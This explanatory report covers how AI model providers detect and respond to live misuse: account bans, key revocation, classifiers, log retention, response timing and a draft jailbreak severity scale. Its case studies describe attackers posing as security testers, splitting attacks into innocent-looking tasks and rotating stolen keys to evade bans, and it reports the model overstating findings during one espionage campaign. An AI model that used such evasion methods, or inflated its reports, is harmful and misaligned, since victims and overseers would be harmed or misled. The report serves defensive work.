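# What an AI model provider can do during a live misuse incident, and how fast

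## Where a provider can intervene, and what "fast" means

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large AI models and sell access to them. Most customers never hold a copy of the model. They send requests through an API, an interface to a model that runs on someone else's computers, and receive answers over the internet. A small number of customers use the models to break into networks, defraud people or spy on dissidents, all of which the companies' rules forbid. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes such operations that state-linked groups, criminals and lone activists ran from December 2025 to August 2026.

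A provider, meaning a company that develops a model and offers it to others, can respond in many ways, from closing one account to switching the model off for everyone. These measures differ in how precisely they target the wrongdoer and how long they take to work. Most work only if the provider, or a company it can call on, still controls access to the model. Often neither controls access to a model with open weights, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run them.

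### What counts as a live misuse incident

A misuse incident is an episode in which people use a model for harm that the provider's rules forbid. It is live while those people still have access.

A customer may have trouble telling a deliberate block from an outage. In May 2026, a customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud asked why its OpenAI models had begun to return an error. Varshney (2026), answering for Microsoft, explained that the error came from an intentional block by the abuse detection system, not an outage.

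Theft of the model itself also falls outside the definition, because someone who copies the weights can run the model without the provider. A stolen API key, the secret string that identifies a customer's requests for billing, only works on the provider's computers, and the provider can cancel it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists model theft among the incident types that existing response frameworks largely fail to cover, along with misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

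In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's investigation identified one of its own internal research models as the main driver, so there was no customer to ban. The case is still relevant to misuse because it shows how a false positive, a legitimate request blocked by mistake, can hinder defenders during an emergency. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open model that they ran themselves.

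### The path of a request

A provider can act at several points as it handles a request to a hosted model. The bluntest measures are to ban the account that sent the request or revoke the key it used. The account may belong to a business whose own users write the requests. Anthropic lets such businesses attach a scrambled identifier for each end user, which helps Anthropic trace a violation to one person. It also advises them to warn, throttle or suspend repeat offenders. If a business attaches no identifiers, the provider may have to choose between asking the business for help and cutting off all of its users.

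The gateway comes next. This is the software that checks the key and counts requests, and the provider can use it to lower a customer's rate limit or block their requests entirely.

The model reads a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before it reads the user's words, and the provider can change these instructions in real time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company can add instructions to steer the reply when a classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests or outputs, flags a suspected attempt to produce spam or malware. In a narrow set of cases, the company stops the reply entirely. A classifier that checks the input can therefore block a request before the model produces anything.

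The provider's options at the model level are less targeted. It can restore an earlier version (a rollback), send some requests to a weaker model, or switch the model off. It can also withdraw a single ability. For example, before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic built in a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

A second classifier checks the output. It can do this while the model is still writing, so the provider can cut a reply off halfway. Such checks use computing power and block some innocent requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested classifiers on both input and output and found that they added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and 0.38% to the refusal rate on 5,000 sampled conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced the computing burden by starting with a lightweight check of the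 model's internal activity to pick out the exchanges that need a closer look.

Once an answer has gone out, the provider cannot recall it and has only its logs to work with, but these can show misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that the company's classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by looking across many requests. For that reason, Anthropic has since June 2026 kept prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had an agreement that it would store nothing. Later review uses these records. For Claude's computer-use tool, Anthropic has software summarise the activity, then summarise the summaries, and pick out users who may be doing harm. Human reviewers check those users, and if they confirm a violation, Anthropic can act on the account.

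### An early catalogue of measures

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out an early and still useful catalogue of what a provider can do after release. They sort the measures into five families:

- restrictions on users, through lists of the blocked or lists of the only people allowed;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour or on the number of applications built on a model;
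- restrictions on capabilities, for instance output filters, a shorter limit on the text a model can take in, or an end to fine-tuning (further training by the customer);
- restrictions on use, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on connecting the model to other software;
- shutdown, which runs from taking the model off the market to cutting the power and destroying the model.

A provider can combine these. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company discovers that people are using its model for a destabilisation campaign and to steal trade secrets. It lowers the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except customers it had listed beforehand, such as emergency services. Such a list makes a broad measure much easier to order, because the provider does not have to weigh stopping the misuse against the risk that an ambulance dispatcher's software will fail.

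The paper also distinguishes containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which removes its cause. If a user is designing a dangerous pathogen with the model's help, disabling the account is containment. Changing the model so that it no longer gives such help is remediation, and may require weeks of retraining and testing. If the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed, but remediation may still prevent the next incident.

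O'Brien and colleagues (2023) reasoned largely from cybersecurity practice and hypothetical cases. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a taxonomy of responses to real AI incidents, has a category for organisations that restrict, pause or limit a system after something goes wrong, so organisations do use at least these measures from the 2023 catalogue. The larger limitation, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, is that their measures work only where the developer or another upstream party controls access. They call the measures largely unenforceable for open models.

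### Four ways of reaching a model

How much control the provider keeps depends on the host, the party that runs the model on its own computers and uses it to answer requests. When customers use the provider's own API, the provider is the host and controls every point on the path.

A cloud platform that resells the model takes over some of these points, and which ones depends on the contract. On Bedrock, the AI service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the model runs in accounts that its developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. For Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS stores traffic for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review what the classifiers flag, and does not share the stored data with the developer. AWS can also suspend a customer. Google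 Cloud also logs and reviews traffic and suspends customers, but customers who want Fable 5 there must agree to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

Microsoft's Foundry platform divides the work differently again. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a service that Anthropic operates itself, even where it runs on Microsoft's machines. Anthropic reviews flagged content, while Microsoft handles login, keys, billing and rate limits. For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's own employees review flagged material unless Microsoft has exempted the customer. During an incident, a provider therefore has to know which platform the traffic came through before it knows whether it can read the logs or close the account.

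The customer may hold some of the evidence too. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, that lets eligible businesses keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Automated systems still search the logs for misuse, but the warnings go to the customer's staff. This suits a case where someone has stolen a bank's key, because the bank has good reason to act. It would help less if the customer were the one misusing the model, so much depends on how carefully Anthropic chooses who is eligible.

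When a model's weights are open, its developer cannot intervene in how others run it. OpenAI does not serve its open gpt-oss models through its own API, so its rate limits do not apply to them. A company that hosts an open model can ban users, filter outputs and keep logs, but it may do none of these. Even a host that monitors for misuse may apply weaker rules to open models. For example, AWS keeps flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock for up to 30 days but exempts gpt-oss from that rule.

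A user who runs the weights at home is the provider, host and customer, and can remove any safeguard that came with the download. OpenAI says in its gpt-oss documentation that it cannot add protections or revoke access after release. If a provider tries to withdraw the weights, copies already exist.

| Point of control | Provider's own API | Cloud platform | Outside host of open weights | User at home |
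|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account, key and gateway | Provider | Mostly the platform | Outside host | None |
| System prompt, classifiers and model version | Provider | Depends on who operates the service | Outside host | User |
| Logs and later review | Provider | Platform, provider or customer, by contract | Outside host, if it keeps logs | User |

### Four intervals

The speed of a response has several parts. Detection time runs from the start of the misuse until the provider notices it, decision time from then until someone orders a measure, and rollout time from the order until the measure works everywhere it is meant to. The misuse continues for the sum of these three periods, so the provider wants them to be short. It also wants a long return time, which runs from when the people responsible lose access until they regain equivalent access.

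When a classifier blocks a request, detection, decision and rollout all happen within that request, because the provider already chose what to block when it set the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this kind of automation where the harm is irreversible, as when a user obtains a pathogen design, because banning the user afterwards is too late.

Other measures require people to act first. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators detect suspicious activity, investigate it, attribute it to someone where the evidence allows, and then disrupt it by banning the accounts. The ban may take seconds to apply, but it comes after the other three steps.

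The cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 give an idea of the delay. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective, took an AI key from one victim and used it for roughly three weeks to attack others. In another of the group's intrusions, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In a separate case, an activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic reports how long the use lasted in these cases but not when it first noticed, so it is unclear how much of that time passed before detection and how much was spent deciding what to do.

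Detection probably took up much of it, because requests on a stolen key appear to come from the key's rightful owner, and the activist deliberately mixed them with the owner's traffic. Even after someone notices, an immediate ban is not always the right decision. Revoking the key may break the owner's product, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that security teams sometimes leave an intruder undisturbed for a while to learn who they are and how to keep them out.

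The paper's framework has four stages, adapted from a US government guide to computer security incidents: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. A provider gains or loses detection time during monitoring, and the rollout takes place during execution. Decision time depends heavily on preparation, when the company decides which signs should trigger a measure and who may order it. In another of the paper's scenarios, a model begins to misbehave at night, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The security team's leader consults a written plan and shuts the model down without waiting for them. During recovery, the company tests its repair, restores service and works out why it missed the problem.

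A provider can carry out even a drastic measure quickly once the decision has been made. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, reports that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and announces the removal of both models for all users. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that the company had shut them off. Anthropic was responding to a legal order rather than a live misuse incident and had nothing to detect, so the case is evidence only about how quickly a provider can roll out a measure.

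Actors who quickly regain access can undo all of this. Anthropic has described resellers that spread traffic across its API and several cloud platforms through networks of fraudulent accounts, and replace each banned account with a new one. One case involved more than 20,000 accounts. Another criminal group's tools automatically switched to a victim's AI keys as soon as they obtained them.

Let T be the sum of detection, decision and rollout time, and R the return time. If the same people keep coming back and each round takes equally long, they have access for a share T / (T + R) of the whole period. With T at three weeks and R at one day, that share is about 95%, and making the rollout an hour faster barely changes it. Reducing T to three hours would lower the share to 11%. Keeping T at three weeks but raising R to three weeks would lower it to half.

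## Noticing misuse and deciding to act

A provider may notice misuse while the model is still answering a request or only after the misuse has gone on for weeks, depending largely on what first alerts it. Anthropic's safeguards plan for ASL-3, a tier of protection against serious misuse, combines methods that work at very different speeds: real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, threat intelligence and a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses.

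### Routes to detection

Classifiers are the fastest way to notice misuse because they examine each request as it arrives. A blocked request can also lead to a wider investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but together these details worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate. Anthropic reported that September that they had traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models.

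A classifier that evaluates one exchange at a time can easily miss an operation whose parts look innocent. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play fictitious people on more than 20 dating apps, with instructions that read like those of an ordinary role-play service. A procurement manager in Moscow made mundane requests for supplier lists and draft price enquiries as part of a scheme to evade European export controls. Sometimes a classifier lets risky work through by design. Anthropic built its biology classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so it hardly impeded a researcher redesigning toxins, work that could lead to medicines as well as poisons.

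Automated review of stored logs takes longer but can reveal such patterns. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get through. Each attempt may look like a stray question, but the attempts are easy to recognize as an attack when viewed together. People must still judge much of what a search finds. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

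Human investigators are even slower, but they can connect accounts that no automated rule links. In one case, they found that about 70 news websites, each posing as an independent local newsroom, shared hosting and belonged to a single Claude customer, a French advertising agency. Anthropic credits its own detection systems and investigations with finding seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report.

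Outside tips led Anthropic to the other two operations. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation built around a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on its own platform, which led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Tips often come late because someone has to see the effects of the misuse first. But a provider can learn things from a tip that it can't learn from its logs. Anthropic, for example, can't see what happens to a propaganda article once the customer has copied it out of Claude.

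### How long the evidence lasts

Three of these routes depend on records. An investigator who receives a tip about last month's attacks can do little if the provider has deleted the prompts from that period.

For this reason Anthropic requires data from its most capable models to be kept for at least 30 days. When it defended the rule in June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule hurt it with customers but argued that it needed the data to research and mitigate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5, Mythos 5 and four later versions as subject to the rule, with the newest dating from November 2026. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it to keep them. By default its staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system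 flags possible harm, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter.

The length of this window limits what an investigation can recover. If a campaign runs for 45 days before anyone becomes suspicious, investigators can read the last 30 days of traffic, but the first 15 are gone unless an automated system flagged them at the time. A 30-day window would have covered the three weeks when affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key, and would only just have covered the month that the activist spent using stolen keys.

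A more serious gap is that the rule applies only to the listed models. Every case in Anthropic's September report involved the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, except for one campaign to copy a model's abilities. Customers of those older models can still have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider stores nothing. The platform behind the chikungunya application used such a service to hide its content. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention. Most of the documented misuse therefore involved models that the strictest monitoring doesn't cover. This may be partly because the newer models' safeguards drive wrongdoers away, but misuse is still easier to hide on the older models.

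Even for the listed models, the rule has exceptions. Eligible businesses can use Fable 5 and its successors without retention until Anthropic's system for keeping logs in the customer's own cloud storage is ready. Classifiers still check these businesses' requests in real time, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if someone abuses it. But Anthropic argues that checking each request separately is not enough against the most sophisticated misuse.

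OpenAI is trying to avoid the trade-off between detecting misuse and offering zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI began testing with early customers in August. The system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, while the customer keeps its zero-retention terms. If it works, it would help most with detection. Deciding how to act could become harder, because an investigator who receives a warning but can't read the conversation may have to ask the customer for evidence or ban an account without it.

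### GTG-1002, a case with dates

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how one provider responded to misuse. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software then divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation.

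Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, when sustained activity triggered its monitoring, and began investigating immediately. Over the next ten days it mapped the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and coordinated with authorities. Its investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amount of data. Anthropic published its account in November, after improving its classifiers for cyberattacks and starting work on earlier detection of autonomous ones.

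The group could do a lot in ten days. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a human spent five to twenty minutes approving what to steal. At the slowest, the two stages together take ten and a half hours, so a single operator could have completed both more than twenty times in ten days. The group also attacked several targets in parallel.

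That calculation exaggerates the likely damage. The group appears to have failed to break into most of its targets, and Claude often overstated its findings, for instance by reporting stolen passwords that did not work. The bans also removed some of the group's access to Claude before the ten days ended, although Anthropic does not say how many accounts it closed each day. However, Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams. A ban cannot remove an intruder who is already inside a network, so for those victims the notification may have mattered more than the ban.

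*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* recounts that independent security researchers disputed Anthropic's claim that the attack was automated to an unprecedented degree. The dates were not part of that dispute, but they also rest on the company's word. Anthropic does not state the most important date, when the group began, so the detection time is unknown.

### Banning at once or watching

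A provider can close each account as soon as it is sure of a violation, or leave the accounts open until it has found the whole network and then close them together. Anthropic's rolling bans were a compromise between the two.

The argument for waiting is that a partial ban warns everyone else involved. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace the accounts in such campaigns to an organisation before it acts, instead of banning them one by one. Watching the accounts for longer can also reveal who the victims are.

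The argument against waiting is that attacks move quickly. Anthropic reports that attackers completed some breaches in two to three hours. After breaking into a software provider, ShinyHunters affiliates copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Another criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating one successful method with small adjustments. If an investigator needs a day to confirm a suspicion, a ban will come too late for the first victim of a three-hour breach but may still protect later ones.

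Cybersecurity teams sometimes watch an intruder before acting, as O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2023, but a company that does this in its own network mostly risks its own data. The case for delay is considerably weaker when an AI provider watches a customer attack someone else, because the delay puts the victim's data at risk and the provider's own model may be carrying out the attack.

The simple model of repeated access shows how much longer a delayed response must keep attackers out to be worthwhile. Again let T be the time from the start of the misuse until the measure works, and R the time from then until the same people return. If the provider watches for an extra period w, the misuse lasts T + w. The share of time for which the attackers have access falls only if the new return time is longer than R × (T + w) / T. For example, if T is two days and R is four, they have access for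 a third of the time. If the provider watches for two more days, it must then keep them out for more than eight days to reduce that share. This calculation treats all days as equally harmful, so it makes waiting look better than it is if the extra days include an irreversible theft.

Waiting is far from certain to gain that much time. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic finished its investigation, banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, but the operator regained access within days.

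The right choice therefore depends on how quickly the harm grows. A campaign to copy a model does its damage gradually, over millions of exchanges, and a propaganda operation may still be writing its first articles when the provider finds it. In such cases, a few days of observation allow relatively little further harm. During an intrusion into someone's network, it is usually better to ban the known accounts and warn the victim right away, even if other accounts then become harder to find.

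### How long the disclosed operations lasted

Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes dozens of operations but rarely gives both the date the company noticed an operation and the date it acted. The table lists the more informative cases, with GTG-1002 from the earlier report for comparison.

| Operation | Reported length | When Anthropic noticed | When it banned accounts |
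|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, espionage | None | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, data theft | About three weeks on one stolen key | No date | No date |
| French-speaking activist, data theft | One month on stolen keys | No date | No date |
| Criminal attacking AI companies | About four days for one campaign | No date | No date |
| Fake dating apps | At least two weeks in April 2026 | No date | No date |
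| Software for a drone swarm | From mid-May 2026 | No date | By August 2026 |
| Bird flu research | Several weeks | May 2026 | No date |
| Chikungunya research platform | None | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| French agency's fake news sites | From mid-2025 | Signs on September 11, 2025 | December 2025 or later |

Only two cases allow a reasonable estimate of the time from noticing to banning. It was up to ten days for GTG-1002 and less than a month for the chikungunya platform. The French agency may have kept its access for much longer. Anthropic reports that it detected signs of coordination on September 11, 2025, when the websites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. If Anthropic noticed the signs that day, at least eleven weeks passed before it disrupted the operation. But that may be the date the articles appeared, and investigators may have found them later.

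We can't estimate an average detection time from these cases, because Anthropic chose them as notable and novel examples. Without dates, outsiders also can't judge whether its monitoring is getting faster. Anthropic may have good reason to withhold some dates, since an attacker who knew the usual detection time could plan around it. But it could still publish a median for all serious cases, which would reveal very little about any one of them.

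### Judging how urgent a jailbreak is

Some incidents begin when someone discovers a jailbreak, rather than with a suspicious customer. The provider then has to decide how dangerous the technique is before it knows who is using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the industry has no agreed way to judge this, and outlines a scale the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

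Anthropic published a fuller draft in July 2026 under the name Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and uses four criteria:

- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist. The top score of 4 goes to output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly accelerates experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if an expert still has to separate the good results from the bad.
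- **Breadth** measures how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** measures how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

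The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the resulting level, for instance if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is 0, however, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

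Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to the flaw then, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. A jailbreak that produced the same behaviour today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing.

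In June, the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. On that evidence, the capability gain is 0, so the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, the lowest rating.

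The government evidently saw it differently. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had apparently used jailbreaks to extract information useful for cyberattacks. The main question is whether to assess a jailbreak by the results the researchers obtained or by everything their technique could have unlocked. Showing that other models can match the results only helps with the first kind of assessment. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but someone has to test this for each new jailbreak, and an urgent case may not allow time for that.

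So far, the scale defines severity more precisely than it defines the response. *Redeploying Fable 5* commits Anthropic to a response only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is actively using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Once Anthropic confirms that a jailbreak is this severe, it will immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations. It sets no deadline for finishing and no timetable for less severe jailbreaks.

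### Objections to the scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave companies a common language, but many then used its scores to decide what to fix first, and the scores worked badly for that. They do not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone did no better at measuring risk than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a method that accounts for such factors.

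The jailbreak scale has a similar weakness. The same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can operate a company's live systems on its own than against a customer service chatbot, yet none of the four criteria measures this difference. Assessors can raise the level at their discretion, which helps, but a common scale should reduce the need for discretion.

Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies drafting the scale will use it to rate their own products. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security foundation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in its success, but the AI companies do have a conflict of interest. In the Fable 5 case, for example, Anthropic ran the comparison that would give its own model's jailbreak the lowest rating while its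 most valuable product was off the market.

Another limitation, which matters more for live incidents, is that the scale rates techniques, while a provider often has to decide what to do about people. A criminal who uses a stolen key to sort stolen data may never need a jailbreak, and without one the operation has no defined CJS level, even if a victim is losing a terabyte of records that night.

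### Who may give the order

Anthropic promises to act immediately once it has confirmed the severity of a jailbreak, but it does not specify who confirms it or how long that may take, so the total time to a decision has no stated limit. *Redeploying Fable 5* announces a team that will monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, but does not specify whether this team may order a mitigation itself or needs approval from someone more senior. Anthropic also promises to investigate significant jailbreaks and notify the government "quickly", without giving a deadline, although some laws set their own reporting deadlines.

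A fixed deadline could force a company to restrict a model before it understands the problem, and a mistaken restriction could disrupt many users. Anthropic protested in June that a narrow potential jailbreak should not cause the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. But if a company has no deadline, someone else may impose one. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued its order after Anthropic had not immediately fixed the flaw or withdrawn the model. The two sides disagreed about how severe the flaw was, and they had no agreed standard for how long the company could take to investigate.

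A sensible plan would require more senior approval for actions that would do more harm if they were mistaken. The person on duty could suspend one suspicious account without asking anyone, because the provider can restore it in the morning. Someone more senior should decide whether to switch off a model for every customer, as long as the plan names a deputy who can make that decision at night. The plan would also need a time limit for each stage, including confirming how severe the misuse is. If a stage reaches its limit, the person on duty would apply a limited, reversible measure while the investigation continues.

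Such a plan is harder to carry out when customers hold their own logs. If the warnings go to the customer's staff and nobody there reads them over a weekend, the provider's response can be delayed until the weekend is over, even if it has a team on duty at all hours.

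## Banning accounts and revoking keys

Most of the misuse cases that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 ended with a ban. To ban an account, the provider simply marks it as closed, and its servers reject any further requests. But the provider wants to stop a person, who may have many accounts or be using someone else's. A ban's effect therefore depends on how much the provider closes and how easily the person can regain access.

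### What a ban switches off

The narrowest action a provider can take is to close a session, meaning one logged-in browser or device. This is enough to remove an intruder who has copied the data that keeps a browser logged in but does not know the password. Revoking an API key stops all the software that uses it. Suspending a user shuts out one person, and closing an organisation shuts out everyone under the same customer account. The widest ban covers a cluster, a group of accounts that the provider believes the same people control.

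| What the provider closes | What stops | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| One session | A single logged-in browser or device | The password and any other sessions |
| One API key | All software that uses the key | The organisation's other keys and its website logins |
| One user | That person's login | Colleagues' logins and shared keys |
| An organisation | All of its users and keys | Accounts that its staff hold under other names |
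| A cluster | Every account the provider has linked | Accounts it has not linked |

A provider may need to take several of these actions against one operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young Indonesian men. The scammers combined automated chat through the API with human workers, who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing victims for money. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. After either ban alone, the scammers could have kept using the other service.

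Anthropic often bans both an account and the organisation behind it. It banned two Iranian surveillance units along with the 16 accounts they held between them. The units worked in different ways, but both were building software for the same case-management system, which stored people's beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts. Closing one unit's accounts would have left the other free to keep supplying the system.

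Before banning a cluster of accounts, the provider has to work out which ones belong together. Shared payment cards, devices and network addresses are useful evidence of varying strength. Anthropic noticed that two of three linked Chinese police and state security operations connected through the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Many unrelated customers may use the same exit point, so sharing one is a poor reason to ban an account, though it does justify a closer look.

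Accounts that share none of these things may still be linked by their output. In another case from February, OpenAI banned accounts defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The users were in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and probably two more countries, but different accounts had generated comments that appeared under the same articles. This kind of link remains even if users change their card, device and country, but it takes longer to find because someone has to search the public internet for text that matches the provider's logs.

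### Work already under way

A ban may not stop an answer that the model is already generating. If the provider checks the account only when a request comes in, the model will finish that answer unless the provider also cancels it, though one more answer rarely matters much.

A ban matters more when the user is running an agent, because an agent carries out a task over many steps. If the agent's software runs on the customer's computer, it must send the model a new request for each step, so it fails at the first step after the ban. If the provider hosts the agent, the task may continue after the user can no longer log in, so the provider needs a separate way to stop it. In both cases, stopping the agent doesn't undo the steps it has already completed. If it was halfway through copying a stolen database, stopping it leaves the rest uncopied. But if the ban was a mistake and the agent was halfway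 through reorganising a company's own database, the damage could outlast the ban.

Some misuse can continue after a ban because it no longer needs the model. A single operator in Bangladesh used Claude to write fabricated political news and built a separate script to publish the resulting videos on YouTube on a schedule set a month ahead. Banning the operator's accounts would stop new stories, but videos already in the queue could keep appearing for weeks unless YouTube removed them. A Russian espionage group had scheduled jobs that automatically renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage.

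The clearest example comes from Mali, where a consultant used Claude to design a national surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards and runs on the service's own computers with local AI models. Anthropic acknowledges that its ban disrupted the consultant's design work but did not affect the platform, which was already finished.

### Stolen keys

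A stolen key presents a different problem because the customer named on the account has done nothing wrong. Anthropic points out that the thief can hide behind the owner's name, resell the key, and use computing power at the owner's expense. A provider that sees an attack coming from a company's key cannot tell at first whether the company is responsible, so it risks banning the victim. Revoking the key stops the attack in either case, while closing the whole organisation's account would punish a company whose key was stolen.

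ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys from several of their targets through the targets' software vendors. They used one of those keys for roughly three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain, probing an identity platform and continuing an earlier attack on a nonprofit. Because the key was stolen at a vendor, its owner could have searched its own systems and found nothing wrong.

The activist who worked for a month on stolen keys, whom Anthropic labels GTG-50029, wrote a scanner that searched public containers (packaged software that anyone can download) for exposed keys and tested which ones worked. A program on the activist's own computer then switched between the working keys. The activist targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. The stolen data included party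 donors' records and a mailbox of 15,000 messages.

If the 14 intrusions all fell within that month and were evenly spread, the activist entered a new organisation about every two days. Revoking one key two days sooner might not have spared an organisation, because the program could have switched to the next key. To stop the campaign, Anthropic had to recognise that one person was using several customers' keys.

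Revocation also interrupts the owner's product until the owner installs a new key, which may take minutes for a small website and much longer for a company that has copied the key into many programs. The provider can avoid the interruption by issuing a new key, letting the owner install it and only then canceling the old one, but a thief keeps access in the meantime. That may be acceptable if the key was exposed an hour ago and nobody has misused it, but it is hard to justify during a live intrusion, because an overlap of half a day would outlast a three-hour breach.

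Customers can prepare by using a separate key for each product. The provider can then revoke a compromised key without stopping the customer's other products.

A replacement key may also be stolen if the victim's device is still infected. One criminal scheme offered discounted access to AI models through fake websites and persuaded visitors to install programs that resembled tools such as Claude Code. The programs collected the visitors' keys and login sessions and sent them to the criminals. When a provider or victim noticed the theft and reset these credentials, the programs stole the replacements from the same device, so revocation protected these victims only until they logged in again. The owner has to clean the device before putting a new key on it.

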